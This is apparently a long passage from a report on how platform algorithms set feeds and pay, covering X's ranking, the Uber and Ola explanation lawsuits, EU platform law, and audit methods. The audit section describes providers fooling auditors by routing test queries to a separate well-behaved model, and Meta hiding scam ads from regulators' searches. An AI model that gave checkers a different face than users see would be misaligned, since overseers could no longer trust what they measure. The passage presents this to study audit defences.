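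The study also covered only one moment per session and left out advertisements, which a reader might consider a drawback. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Reading and rating twenty tweets differs from scrolling. The researchers also had GPT-4 rate the content of the tweets, and its ratings broadly agreed with the participants'.

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed for each participant, made of the ten tweets the participant most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other political side and tweets that attacked the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. The researchers also tried breaking ties between equally wanted tweets by putting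 the less hostile ones first, which greatly reduced hostility without filling the feed with tweets from the participant's own side. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, so a platform with thousands of candidates might do better.

### Experiments that changed the feed

Surveys of single tweets do not show the effects of weeks of algorithmic ranking. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026).

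Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched from the newest-first feed to the algorithm used X more and became more conservative in their opinions. These users were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

People who switched the other way, from the algorithm to the newest-first feed, did not become less conservative. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, explains that the algorithm had led users to follow new accounts, and that they kept following them after it was off. Many of these accounts belonged to conservative activists. So people who return to the newest-first feed still see a selection that the algorithm helped to make. The algorithm had probably also influenced whom Milli and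 colleagues' participants followed, and therefore the newest-first feed used for comparison, so the true gap may be larger than the one they measured.

By contrast, a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election took people off the ranking algorithm and found no significant effect on how they felt about political opponents. Gauthier and colleagues offer their result as a possible explanation, since turning an algorithm off cannot undo what it did earlier. The platforms may also differ. Even on X, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* found that seven weeks of the algorithm did not change which party people identified with or the hostility between the parties. Milli and colleagues found that readers felt worse about the other side just after reading a tweet, but that feeling may not last.

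Readers whose opinions change have not necessarily lost anything, and may be glad to have learned something. The experiment also does not show whether anyone at X intended the shift. It tested the 2023 feed, which X has since rebuilt, so the size and direction of the effect may differ now.

### Does engagement reveal what people want?

X treats a reader's likes, replies and shares as evidence of what is relevant to her, and there is a good case for doing so. People may tell a researcher that they want serious news and then spend the evening on gossip, and there is no obvious reason to trust what they said over what they did. X cannot ask readers about every post. Its formula counts some signs of dislike by giving negative weights to blocking, muting and reporting, and anyone who objects to the ranking can switch to the Following feed. Milli and colleagues' survey also supports X's approach,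 since respondents slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall.

The argument is weakest for posts that provoke people. A reader may spend two minutes writing a furious reply to a post she wishes she had never seen, and X will record a reply and two minutes of attention. The August code adds 0.004 points for each second that X expects her to look at a post. On these weights, a predicted 25 seconds is worth as much as a 20% chance of a like. X counts the post against its author only if she takes a further step, such as muting him. This fits the survey, in which the algorithm did worst on political tweets and raised anger the most on them.

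Readers' stated wishes are not a perfect guide either, since the third feed protected people from criticism of their own side. Still, X could compare both sides of the split. Its code already has a place for a survey, at the twelfth position in the feed. If X asked a random sample of each feed's readers whether their session had been worth the time, it could learn whether the extra minutes benefited anyone besides X.

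### The opacity that remains

Publishing the code made public much of what had been secret about the rules that people at X wrote by hand. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by a factor of two to four. Twitter's subscription page had mentioned priority for subscribers' replies but not this larger advantage for their ordinary tweets. The company gained subscription income from the boost, while other people's tweets had to compete with the boosted ones.

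Subscribers could have a similar advantage in the rebuilt system even if no line of code creates it. The older system used hundreds of facts that engineers had chosen, and X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". If subscribers' posts attracted more replies in the training data, the network could learn to predict more replies for posts like theirs, and nobody would find that by reading the code. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher who assessed the January release, says in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the publication is not very meaningful because AI now mostly fills the feed and the data behind it are unclear.

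X's new label tool has the same limit. X is testing it with a random group of accounts at least a year old. The tool gives them a file of any labels from the past month that might have limited their reach. For example, a user whose posts have stopped spreading can learn from the file that X did not label them as spam, but not why the network now predicts fewer replies to her.

X still keeps the live model, its training data and the advertising auction secret, though it could publish more of these. But the main form of opacity left in the ranking is inscrutability. An outsider with the live model's weights could reproduce the 6% chance of a reply to the insult, but probably could not give a reason for it that the reader or the columnist would recognise.

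People cannot determine a ranking rule's effect just by reading it. The Knight Institute warned that doubling a post's score does not necessarily double its reach, because readers' reactions to the post influence how widely the system shows it next. Only Twitter could know the true boost, and only if it had run an experiment. The outside reviewers whom Musk promised to invite could confirm that the live code matches the public version, but somebody would still have to ask readers what they gain from the feed, as Milli and colleagues did.

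## European lawsuits and laws on explaining automated decisions

X chose how much of its code to publish, but European law lets people demand information that a company would rather keep private, as the Oxford researchers did with Uber's fares. Drivers have also gone to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, to make Uber and its competitor Ola explain how their software sets pay, assigns trips and closes accounts.

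### What the law promises

The drivers relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. Article 15 gives people the right to a copy of their data and, for certain automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that software makes without a human and that have legal effects on a person or affect her about as seriously. The GDPR gives the example of a computer refusing an online credit application. Article 22 generally forbids such decisions unless the person has explicitly consented, a law authorises them, or they are necessary for a contract with her. Even when consent or a contract permits the decision, she can ask for a human to intervene, give her own view and contest the result.

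An explanation is therefore harder to get than a copy of one's data. The cleaner who earns $13 for a job can ask for her records without giving a reason. To make the company explain why it paid her $13, she has to show that no human chose the amount and that it affects her significantly. The company holds most of the evidence on whether a human chose it.

### The judgments of 2021

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled on two cases that drivers had brought against Uber and one against Ola. Some wanted evidence that they were employees, while others had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, call the Ola ruling the first they know of in Europe to recognise a GDPR right to an explanation.

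That right covered very little at first. The judges made Ola explain only the automatic deductions it took from drivers' pay when its software marked a trip as invalid. Ola had to disclose the main criteria and their role, so that drivers could check whether a deduction was correct and lawful. The judges considered a deduction significant because it reduced what the driver had earned under the contract. But they found that the drivers had not shown a significant effect from Ola's earnings profiles, Ola's system for assigning trips, or Uber's matching of drivers and passengers. They also refused a request about Uber's "upfront pricing" system, according to *March 2021*, a case summary from WageIndicator, a foundation that tracks labour law.

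So a driver who lost £5 of agreed pay could find out why, but a driver offered £5 less than they might have been could not, although in economic terms both were equally worse off. Dynamic pricing affects drivers through the offer, so in 2021 the right to an explanation did not cover the decisions that matter most for dividing the fare.

The dismissed drivers lost because they did not dispute Uber's statement that its software only flagged possible fraud and that a team of employees decided whether to close an account. Dutch courts treat an undisputed statement as proven. In April the same court ordered Uber to reinstate another group of drivers, finding that their dismissals could be regarded as solely automated, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes. Uber had not appeared in court to dispute those drivers'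 account. The court did not test in either case how Uber's staff and software worked together.

### The appeal rulings of 2023

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely reversed these results.

| Decision | District court, March 2021 | Court of appeal, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber matches drivers with passengers | No explanation required | Uber must explain |
| Uber sets prices and pay in advance | No explanation required | Uber must explain |
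| Uber closes accounts over suspected fraud | Not solely automated | Automated, and Uber must explain |
| Ola profiles drivers' earnings | No explanation required | Ola must explain |

The appeal judges reasoned that Uber's pricing applied to every trip, so a driver faced "successive decisions, each with financial consequences", according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, which draws mostly on the claimants' account. The same reasoning applies to the cleaner, since a $2 cut hardly matters on one job but costs her $2,000 over 1,000 jobs a year.

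The judges found that Uber's human review of dismissals was little more than "a purely symbolic act". The reviewers worked in an office in Kraków, Uber had not made clear what qualifications they had, and the drivers had no chance to be heard. Uber replied that its human review was meaningful and that the rulings concerned only a few British drivers dismissed between 2018 and 2020.

The companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. They objected that this would expose trade secrets. Metikoš (2023) reports in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the judges considered a complete refusal unnecessary and disproportionate, because the companies could give partial information and still protect their secrets. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the judges also gave Uber a month to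 supply the drivers' data and rejected PDF files as a substitute for a machine-readable format. Researchers need a machine-readable format to calculate a take rate from thousands of trips.

The judges limited the right to an explanation to decisions covered by Article 22, so it applies only if software alone made the decision. Metikoš, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argues that the wording allows a broader reading and that Austria's privacy regulator had adopted one in 2020. He is concerned about decisions that are largely prepared by software but formally made by an employee.

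The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that a credit score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that Uber's staff almost never overruled could count as an automated decision, even if an employee closed the account.

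### How far Uber complied

Six months after the appeal, the district court found that Uber had not given two dismissed drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, the explanation they were due. Uber owed them €584,000, or €4,000 a day for 146 days, and the sum would grow each day until Uber complied. *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a record kept by the EU research agency Eurofound, confirms the amounts.

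Uber had sent the drivers more details about its human review, which the appeal judges had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing on the factors its software used. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, an account by the drivers' union ADCU, quotes the judge's suggestion that Uber might not want to give "an insight into its business and revenue model". Uber said it was protecting its security and trade secrets. Detailed fraud criteria would help fraudsters, but Uber could explain at least some dismissals. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reports that the court accepted its explanation of a third driver's dismissal.

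The Dutch privacy regulator went further in August 2026 and fined Uber €824.99 million. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber's software had automatically suspended accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings and permanently closed them when ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The regulator also found that Uber had told drivers too little about this. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine.

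The fine punishes Uber but does not repay the drivers for lost income. Like the 2023 penalty, it concerns closed accounts and not pay.

### What counts as an explanation

The most detailed European ruling on explanations of automated decisions came from a dispute over a phone contract that cost €10 a month. An Austrian phone company refused a customer, whom the courts call CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain personal facts "equal weighting" and sent her a score that indicated very good credit.

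A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. With these she could have checked whether the explanation was true. The Vienna judges asked the EU's highest court how much of this the law required.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result in the person's own case. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The ruling in effect addresses what Burrell calls technical illiteracy, which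 was also a problem with X's published code.

They also ruled that a complicated system does not excuse a company from explaining it. They suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much a change in her data would have changed the result. The cleaning company could tell the cleaner that it would have offered her $15 instead of $13 if she had refused more jobs last month. Its engineers can find this out by changing one input and running the model again. They don't need to understand the weights, so the model's complexity is a weak reason for not explaining the result.

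Such an answer can still mislead, because a company that uses 60 facts about a driver could vary a harmless one and leave out the one that costs her the most. She cannot detect this from a single answer, just as CK could not have checked hers without other people's scores, which the judges did not give her. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The judges also ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. Companies can therefore no longer decide for themselves that their pricing method is too valuable to explain, but a driver may need a lawsuit or a complaint to find out whether an explanation is honest.

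### The collective claim over dynamic pay

The earlier cases were about whether Uber had to explain its decisions. In September 2026 WIE International, a Dutch foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange, asked the Amsterdam District Court to declare Uber's way of setting pay unlawful. The claim covers anyone who has driven at least one Uber trip since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the United Kingdom.

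The published summary, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, makes three accusations against Uber:

- Its software sets drivers' pay and assigns trips without human involvement, which Article 22 forbids.
- It trained its algorithms on drivers' personal data without a valid legal basis, and told drivers too little about it.
- It sent drivers' data to the United States from August 2021 to November 2023 without the required safeguards.

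The 2023 appeal rulings help with the first accusation because the judges treated Uber's pricing as a decision covered by Article 22, though they did not have to decide whether it was lawful. Uber could argue that automated pricing is necessary for a contract to supply rides within minutes, because no employee could price every trip by hand. The drivers can answer that Uber worked for years with fixed rates for time and distance. That is a good argument against this system, though software calculated the old rates too.

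The foundation wants Uber to stop these practices, destroy the data it used and compensate drivers. It also asks for Uber's gains from using the data. If the judges agreed, they would probably need Uber's own figures on fares and pay, so the claim could reveal how fares are split even though the GDPR does not directly require Uber to disclose this.

Oxera, the consultancy that estimated drivers' losses for the foundation, used trip data that drivers had obtained through access requests. The averages count only drivers who earned less per hour. The last column shows what the average loss would be across all drivers in the data if the others had neither gained nor lost.

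| | Drivers in the data who earned less per hour | Their average loss a year | Average over all drivers, if the others broke even |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 66.7% | £5,337 | £3,560 |
| Netherlands | 48% | €7,508 | €3,604 |

If some of the other drivers earned more, the average loss over all drivers is smaller than in the last column. This matters most in the Netherlands, where more than half of the drivers in the data did not lose money. Losses among one group of drivers do not establish how much money went to Uber, and some of what the Dutch drivers lost may have gone to other drivers, as at Shipt.

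An Uber spokesman told AFP that drivers see the destination and pay beforehand and are free to refuse any trip. He also said most of the fare still goes to drivers and Uber's percentage has remained stable, according to Noovo Info's *Uber visé par une action collective de chauffeurs à échelle européenne* (2026). Drivers cannot learn the fare from either point, and a stable average could still hide a larger percentage on expensive trips.

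A commercial backer, Innsworth Capital, pays the costs of the claim. If the drivers win, it can receive up to 25% of their compensation, or 22.5% from union members, unless Uber has to pay the fee. These terms appear on the claimants' website, Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*. The site invites drivers from the whole EU to sign up, but the published summary of the claim names only seven countries.

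### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has also written rules specifically for platform companies in the Platform Work Directive of 2024, which gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put them into national law. If a country misses that deadline, a driver there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company and has to rely on the GDPR. Britain is outside the EU, so the directive does not cover the British drivers whose cases shaped this area of law.

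The directive requires several things of the companies:

- They must tell workers in writing which kinds of decisions their software takes or supports, including the pricing of individual jobs. They must list the main factors, the relative importance of each, and how a worker's own data or behaviour affects the result. Workers must get this by their first working day and before any change that affects their working conditions.
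- They must explain any individual decision that software took or supported. If they close an account or refuse to pay for work, they must give written reasons, and the worker can demand a review.
- A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account.
- They must give workers' representatives more detailed information, and do so before introducing a new system. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a company with more than 250 workers in the country generally has to pay for one.
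- At least every two years, they must evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers, and share the results with the representatives.

The directive covers decisions that software merely "supported", so it closes the gap that worried Metikoš, at least for platform workers. Uber could not avoid explaining a decision by having an employee approve it. The main disclosure rules also protect self-employed people, which matters in the Netherlands, where the Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused in January 2026 to classify all Uber drivers as employees, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026).

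The directive could reveal whether Uber uses drivers' past behaviour to set pay offers, which British drivers have been unable to find out. If Uber does, it will have to say so in the EU and explain the effect, but it does not have to disclose what the passenger paid. Companies must also report workers' average income and hours to the authorities and to workers' representatives, but not the total that customers paid, which is also needed to calculate the take rate.

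### Reasons without the split

The European rights differ in what they would tell the cleaner who earned $13 on a job for which the customer paid $20.

| Right | What she could learn | What she might still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of her data (GDPR) | Her pay, ratings and refusals, and the $20 if the company stores it with her jobs | Why the company offered $13 |
| Explanation of a decision (GDPR) | That she would have received $15 if she had refused more jobs | That the customer paid $20 |
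| Notice of how the system works (Platform Work Directive) | That refusals affect pay, and how much they count compared with distance | That the customer paid $20 |

A driver can learn the company's share only from the copy of her data, and the right to that copy is also the one that does not depend on Article 22. But the copy helps only if the company stores the fare in her records, and Uber's files lacked it for a year. A company could also leave the fare out by arguing that it is the customer's data or its own business information. One driver's file shows the split only for her own trips, so finding a pattern takes many volunteers.

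An explanation may not reveal the objective either. Two cleaning companies with the same prediction model but different objectives could list the same factors in the same order of importance, even though one would pay her $15 and the other $13. The EU judges require a company to describe the principles it "actually applied", and a regulator could read this to include the objective. She would learn more from a sentence such as "we choose the offer that we expect to earn us the most" than from a ranked list of factors.

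The GDPR protects people, not companies, so an incorporated business that sells on Amazon or advertises on Google cannot use Article 15 to find out about its own costs.

### Proposals to narrow the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would let organisations refuse a request for data, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Some requests are burdensome, and people sometimes use them as leverage in unrelated disputes, but drivers have used theirs to prove employment, calculate Uber's take rate and estimate damages, and Uber could call all of these abuse. In 2021 the Amsterdam judges rejected the charge of abuse. They held that drivers did not need a special reason, and that checking the accuracy and lawfulness of the data was sufficient. The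 Commission's wording would give companies a new basis for alleging abuse.

Another proposed change would allow an automated decision on the ground that it is necessary for a contract, even if a human could have made it. That would strengthen Uber's best defence against the collective claim, at least for future pay decisions. Drivers would still have the right to ask for human intervention and to contest the result.

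Britain has already relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general restriction on automated decisions with one that mainly covers decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. For other automated decisions, a company has to inform people and let them object and ask for a human to intervene. The British drivers in the Amsterdam claim are relying on the stricter EU law, arguing that a Dutch company, Uber B.V., is jointly responsible for their data.

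## What outside audits can and cannot measure

A driver who receives an explanation from Uber can check it only against her own trips. An audit, a systematic test of what a system does, can give her more to compare. Travel agents did an early audit by eye. In the 1970s they could book most airlines' flights through SABRE, a computer system owned by American Airlines. The airline's staff learned that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and chose sorting criteria that favoured American's own flights (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014, *Auditing Algorithms*). Agents and rival airlines noticed that the top flight was often longer and more expensive than others. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the airline had built the system to favour its own flights. In 1984 US regulators ordered booking systems to give their sorting criteria and weights to anyone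 who asked.

The bias in SABRE was visible on a single screen. Platforms now often show each user something different, so auditors usually have to collect results from many people to find a pattern.

### The audit designs

Sandvig and colleagues describe five ways to audit a platform. They adapted the idea from discrimination studies, in which researchers send employers matching job applications under different names and compare the replies.

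In a code audit, the researcher reads the software, which reveals the rules people wrote and sometimes the system's objective, but not how much money passed through it. Code can also be hard to interpret without data. Expert programmers publicly disagreed about what one part of Reddit's published ranking code did, and some investigated by feeding data into it.

In a user audit, people report what they see or let software record it. Recording is more reliable, since people misremember and misreport. A scraping audit uses a program to request pages repeatedly, and it usually captures only public information such as prices. In a sock puppet audit, researchers create fake accounts that differ in only one respect, such as age, so that trait probably explains any difference in what the platform shows them.

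A crowdsourced audit replaces the fake accounts with paid or volunteer testers, as in the Instacart investigation. Sandvig and colleagues thought this was the most promising design. They mention a website where customers of Priceline, a travel site that let people bid for hotel rooms, shared their bids and the results. Some concluded that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as guidance was probably false. They could test the guidance because they had made the bids themselves, but they could not tell from the bids what the hotels received.

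Data access requests and regulators' legal powers add two more routes. The table shows what each can reveal about the rule, the objective and the split.

| Method | Rule | Objective | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code | Hand-written rules, but little of what a model learned | Sometimes | No |
| Recording what users see | Patterns, with uncertain causes | No | Only if users' records include both price and pay |
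| Scraping | Patterns in public results | No | Rarely |
| Fake accounts | The effect of one factor at a time | No | Rarely |
| Hired or volunteer testers | The effect of one factor at a time | No | Only with testers on both sides of a deal |
| Data access requests | Some factors | Rarely | Only if the file includes both price and pay |
| Regulator access | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Testing a system's behaviour is a weak way to identify its objective, because different objectives can produce the same result. A feed full of angry posts might come from a company that wants anger, or from one that wants replies and gets anger as a side effect. Regulators can read a company's instructions to its engineers, but they investigate few companies, and each investigation takes years.

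### Why the split needs both sides of a deal

The take rate, 1 − (pay ÷ price), depends on both the cleaner's pay and the customer's price, so neither amount alone is enough to calculate it. If a customer's price rises from $20 to $22, the extra $2 may go to the company or to the cleaner.

An auditor with separate samples of customer prices and worker pay can estimate a company's pooled take rate, the share of total spending it keeps, but not how the rate varies between jobs. Suppose two jobs cost customers $10 and $20, and the workers receive $8 and $12. The company keeps $10 of the $30, or 33%, whichever payment belongs to which job. But if the $8 went with the $10 job, the take rates were 20% and 40%, and if it went with the $20 job, they were 60% and −20%. Measuring this spread, which can show whether a company takes far more from some people than others, requires the price and the pay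 for the same job. The British researchers and FairFare had both from Uber's records.

### How long a price rise can stay hidden

Even an auditor who needs only prices may wait a long time for an answer. Suppose an advertiser's weekly price per click has a standard deviation of 10%, so that about two weeks in three fall within 10% of the average. The advertiser suspects that the platform has raised its prices by 5%. It compares the average price before and after the suspected change, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm (the 5% level) and wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (80% power). The number of weeks it needs on each side is

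n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ rise)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With a standard deviation of 10% and a rise of 5%, n is about 63, so the advertiser needs 63 weeks of data before the change and 63 after it, nearly two and a half years in all. A 10% rise would take 16 weeks on each side, and a 2.5% rise would take 252. Halving the rise quadruples the number of weeks needed, so Google's staff had good reason to favor small increases.

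The real wait would probably be longer. The formula treats each week as independent, but a high price one week often continues into the next, so each extra week adds less information. The formula also assumes that the advertiser knows when the change happened. An advertiser that tests every possible date will get more false alarms unless it requires stronger evidence.

Pooling records helps because one advertiser's random ups and downs partly cancel another's. Changes that affect everyone at once, such as Christmas demand, do not cancel. In the table's middle column, all the variation is particular to each advertiser. In the right-hand column, a quarter of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) comes from shocks common to all of them.

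| Advertisers pooled | Weeks on each side, no common shocks | Weeks on each side, with common shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 63 |
| 10 | 7 | 21 |
| 100 | 1 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 16 |

When shocks affect all advertisers at once, increasing the sample from 100 advertisers to 10,000 shortens the audit by only one week. The auditor needs a comparison group that experienced the same shocks but not the price rise. The platform can easily create one by raising prices for 100 randomly chosen advertisers and leaving them unchanged for 100 others. Christmas then affects both groups equally, and one week is enough to detect a 5% difference. Outsiders seldom know who is in which group. The Instacart volunteers avoided this problem by checking prices at the same moment, and the Shipt researchers by recalculating each order under the old formula.

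### How audits go wrong

More data does not help an auditor who samples the wrong people. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Californian data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They measured the gap between how often it predicted a high income for men and for women. The true gap was 0.01. When they tested the same model on people from other states, as an auditor without the company's data might, the measured gap was wrong by about 0.13 on average. A common rule of thumb treats gaps above 0.2 as unacceptable, and data from any of six states, including Utah and Wyoming, would have led the auditor to the wrong verdict.

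Who volunteers can also skew an audit of take rates. If a company takes 10% of short trips and 40% of long ones, volunteers who mostly drive long trips will make its average share look too high, however many of them sign up. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest that, to protect the people in the data, companies give auditors either the real data with random noise added or artificial data that imitates it. This would correct the sample, but only if the company prepared the data honestly.

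A company that recognises an auditor can also answer differently. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) considers an auditor who sends all the test questions through a special channel that the company provides. The company can connect that channel to a second, well-behaved model, and the auditor has no way to tell. One defence is to get some of the answers from elsewhere, for example by putting the same questions to the public service. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates how often this works. If the outside answers are reliable, the chance of catching a company that changed m of its n answers with k checks is

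1 − (1 − m ÷ n)ᵏ

Suppose an auditor asks about 500 men and 500 women and finds a gap of 0.24, just over the limit of 0.2. The company can bring the gap down to the limit by changing 20 of the 1,000 answers. Fifty random checks would catch a changed answer 64% of the time, and 150 would catch one 95% of the time.

Something similar happened in Japan in 2024. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a public Ad Library where anyone can search its ads. Internal documents described in a Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2025), show that Meta learned that Japanese regulators were searching the library to judge how well the company dealt with scams. Employees identified the keywords and celebrity names people searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. They wanted problem content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators,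 and journalists".

Meta replied that it removed these ads from its platforms as well as the library, so users saw fewer scams. That helped users, but it also meant the searches were no longer a fair sample of what they saw. Meta also had money at stake, earning as much as $7 billion a year from scam ads it considered "high risk". Its staff estimated that checking every advertiser's identity would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%.

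Auditors can also be dishonest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) studies platforms that secretly cooperate with one of several auditors and notes that earlier defences mostly assumed the auditor could be trusted.

Legal risks and professional rules can stop researchers before they get a result. In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues warned that scraping and fake accounts could break America's anti-hacking law, and that some academic associations would not accept research that violated a website's terms of service. They argued for "regulation toward auditability", which would protect and fund audits in the public interest. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, wanted regulators to be able to penalise platforms that disrupt independent audits.

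Explanation tools can mislead auditors too. Many of them divide a model's output among its inputs. For a $20 cleaning job, such a tool might report an average price of $14, plus $4 for distance and $2 for evening work. These parts add up to the price, but they would be the same whether the cleaner received $15 or $13. Only an auditor with access to both the price and the pay could apply the tool to the difference and learn which factors raise the company's cut.

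Some explanations for recommendations are false. In an earlier experiment cited in *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to test accounts that had never commented on anything.

### Fake teenagers on TikTok

An EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), forbids platforms from showing minors ads chosen by profiling, which means using a person's data to predict things like their interests. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues tested whether TikTok complies in *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026). They created pairs of fake accounts in Germany with the same gender and interest, one aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. Each account spent a day searching for videos that matched its interest. Then, for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025, it scrolled through TikTok's main feed, watching,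 liking and saving the matching videos and skipping the rest.

An AI model sorted the 7,095 videos using three frames from each. It separated formal ads, which TikTok is paid to show, from creator ads, in which people or brands promote products in ordinary videos. Creators are supposed to label these ads but rarely did. To measure profiling, the researchers took the share of an account's ads that matched its interest and subtracted the share on the same topic among ads shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. For example, 41 of the 44 creator ads shown to the teenage gaming account were about gaming, compared with none of the 193 shown to the other two teenage accounts, a difference of 93 percentage points.

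| Account | Formal ads | Profiling (points) | Creator ads | Profiling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, teenager | 21 | −24 | 148 | +86 |
| Beauty, adult | 6 | +16 | 240 | +60 |
| Fitness, teenager | 0 | – | 45 | +84 |
| Fitness, adult | 301 | +10 | 233 | +67 |
| Gaming, teenager | 7 | +33 | 44 | +93 |
| Gaming, adult | 208 | +14 | 93 | +87 |

The researchers concluded that TikTok complies with the ban for formal ads, but that teenagers still see heavily profiled advertising in creators' videos. The ban doesn't cover this advertising because, under the DSA, something is an advertisement only if the platform is paid to promote it.

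The evidence on formal ads is thin because the three teenage accounts saw only 28 in total. The difference in quantity is more convincing, since the fitness and gaming adult accounts saw 509 formal ads and the matching teenage accounts saw 7. The profiling of creator ads is partly a result of how the accounts behaved. An account that likes and saves beauty videos will get more beauty videos, some of which will promote products. The experiment doesn't show that TikTok selects the promotional ones on purpose. The researchers dropped a fourth pair of accounts, interested in politics, because the model labelled their videos poorly.

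The audit could not confirm whether brands had paid creators, or show what TikTok earned from the time the test accounts spent watching. It used a model to identify unlabelled ads from clues such as product names and discount codes. People who checked a sample agreed with the model about 90% of the time, but they could not see whether a brand had paid the creator either.

### The Digital Services Act

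The DSA requires platforms to state the main factors in their rankings in their terms and conditions, and to let users change the settings where there is a choice. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) summarises the further duties of sites that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. These sites must offer a feed that does not use profiling, publish a database of their advertisements, assess the risks their systems create, commission an independent audit, give researchers access to data, and explain their algorithms to regulators. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide yearly revenue. Amazon lost a court challenge to its place on the list of sites with these duties and has appealed. The list grew in August 2026 to include ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit.

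The risks include illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, health and children. None of these is directly about fees or prices, so a company could pass its audit without anyone checking how it divides money with its users.

*Beyond the Checkbox* compares the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in 2024. The accounting firms EY and KPMG used standards derived from financial auditing. They inspected documents, interviewed staff and checked that controls existed. EY wrote that YouTube sorts minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy" but gave no figures. For Meta, it accepted the ages users had typed in. KPMG admitted that it could not obtain enough evidence that TikTok's ranking options had worked throughout the year, and TikTok received the worse result. In these four reports, an auditor's candour seems to have hurt its client more than vagueness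 did. The paper uses only the public versions, and the confidential ones may contain better evidence. It calls for audits to include tests with simulated users, like the TikTok experiment.

Later audits have not all been lenient. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. It also notes that the documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe.

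The European Commission has found problems that yearly reports did not solve. On 3 December 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads, a risk that stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly assessments (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still reply. In November the EU told TikTok to change its feed (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

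*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a page from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways researchers can get platform data. One covers information that is already public on the platform. The other can include internal data, but a national regulator must first approve the researcher. Both are for studying the risks listed in the law, so someone who wants to measure a take rate would have to connect it to one of those risks.

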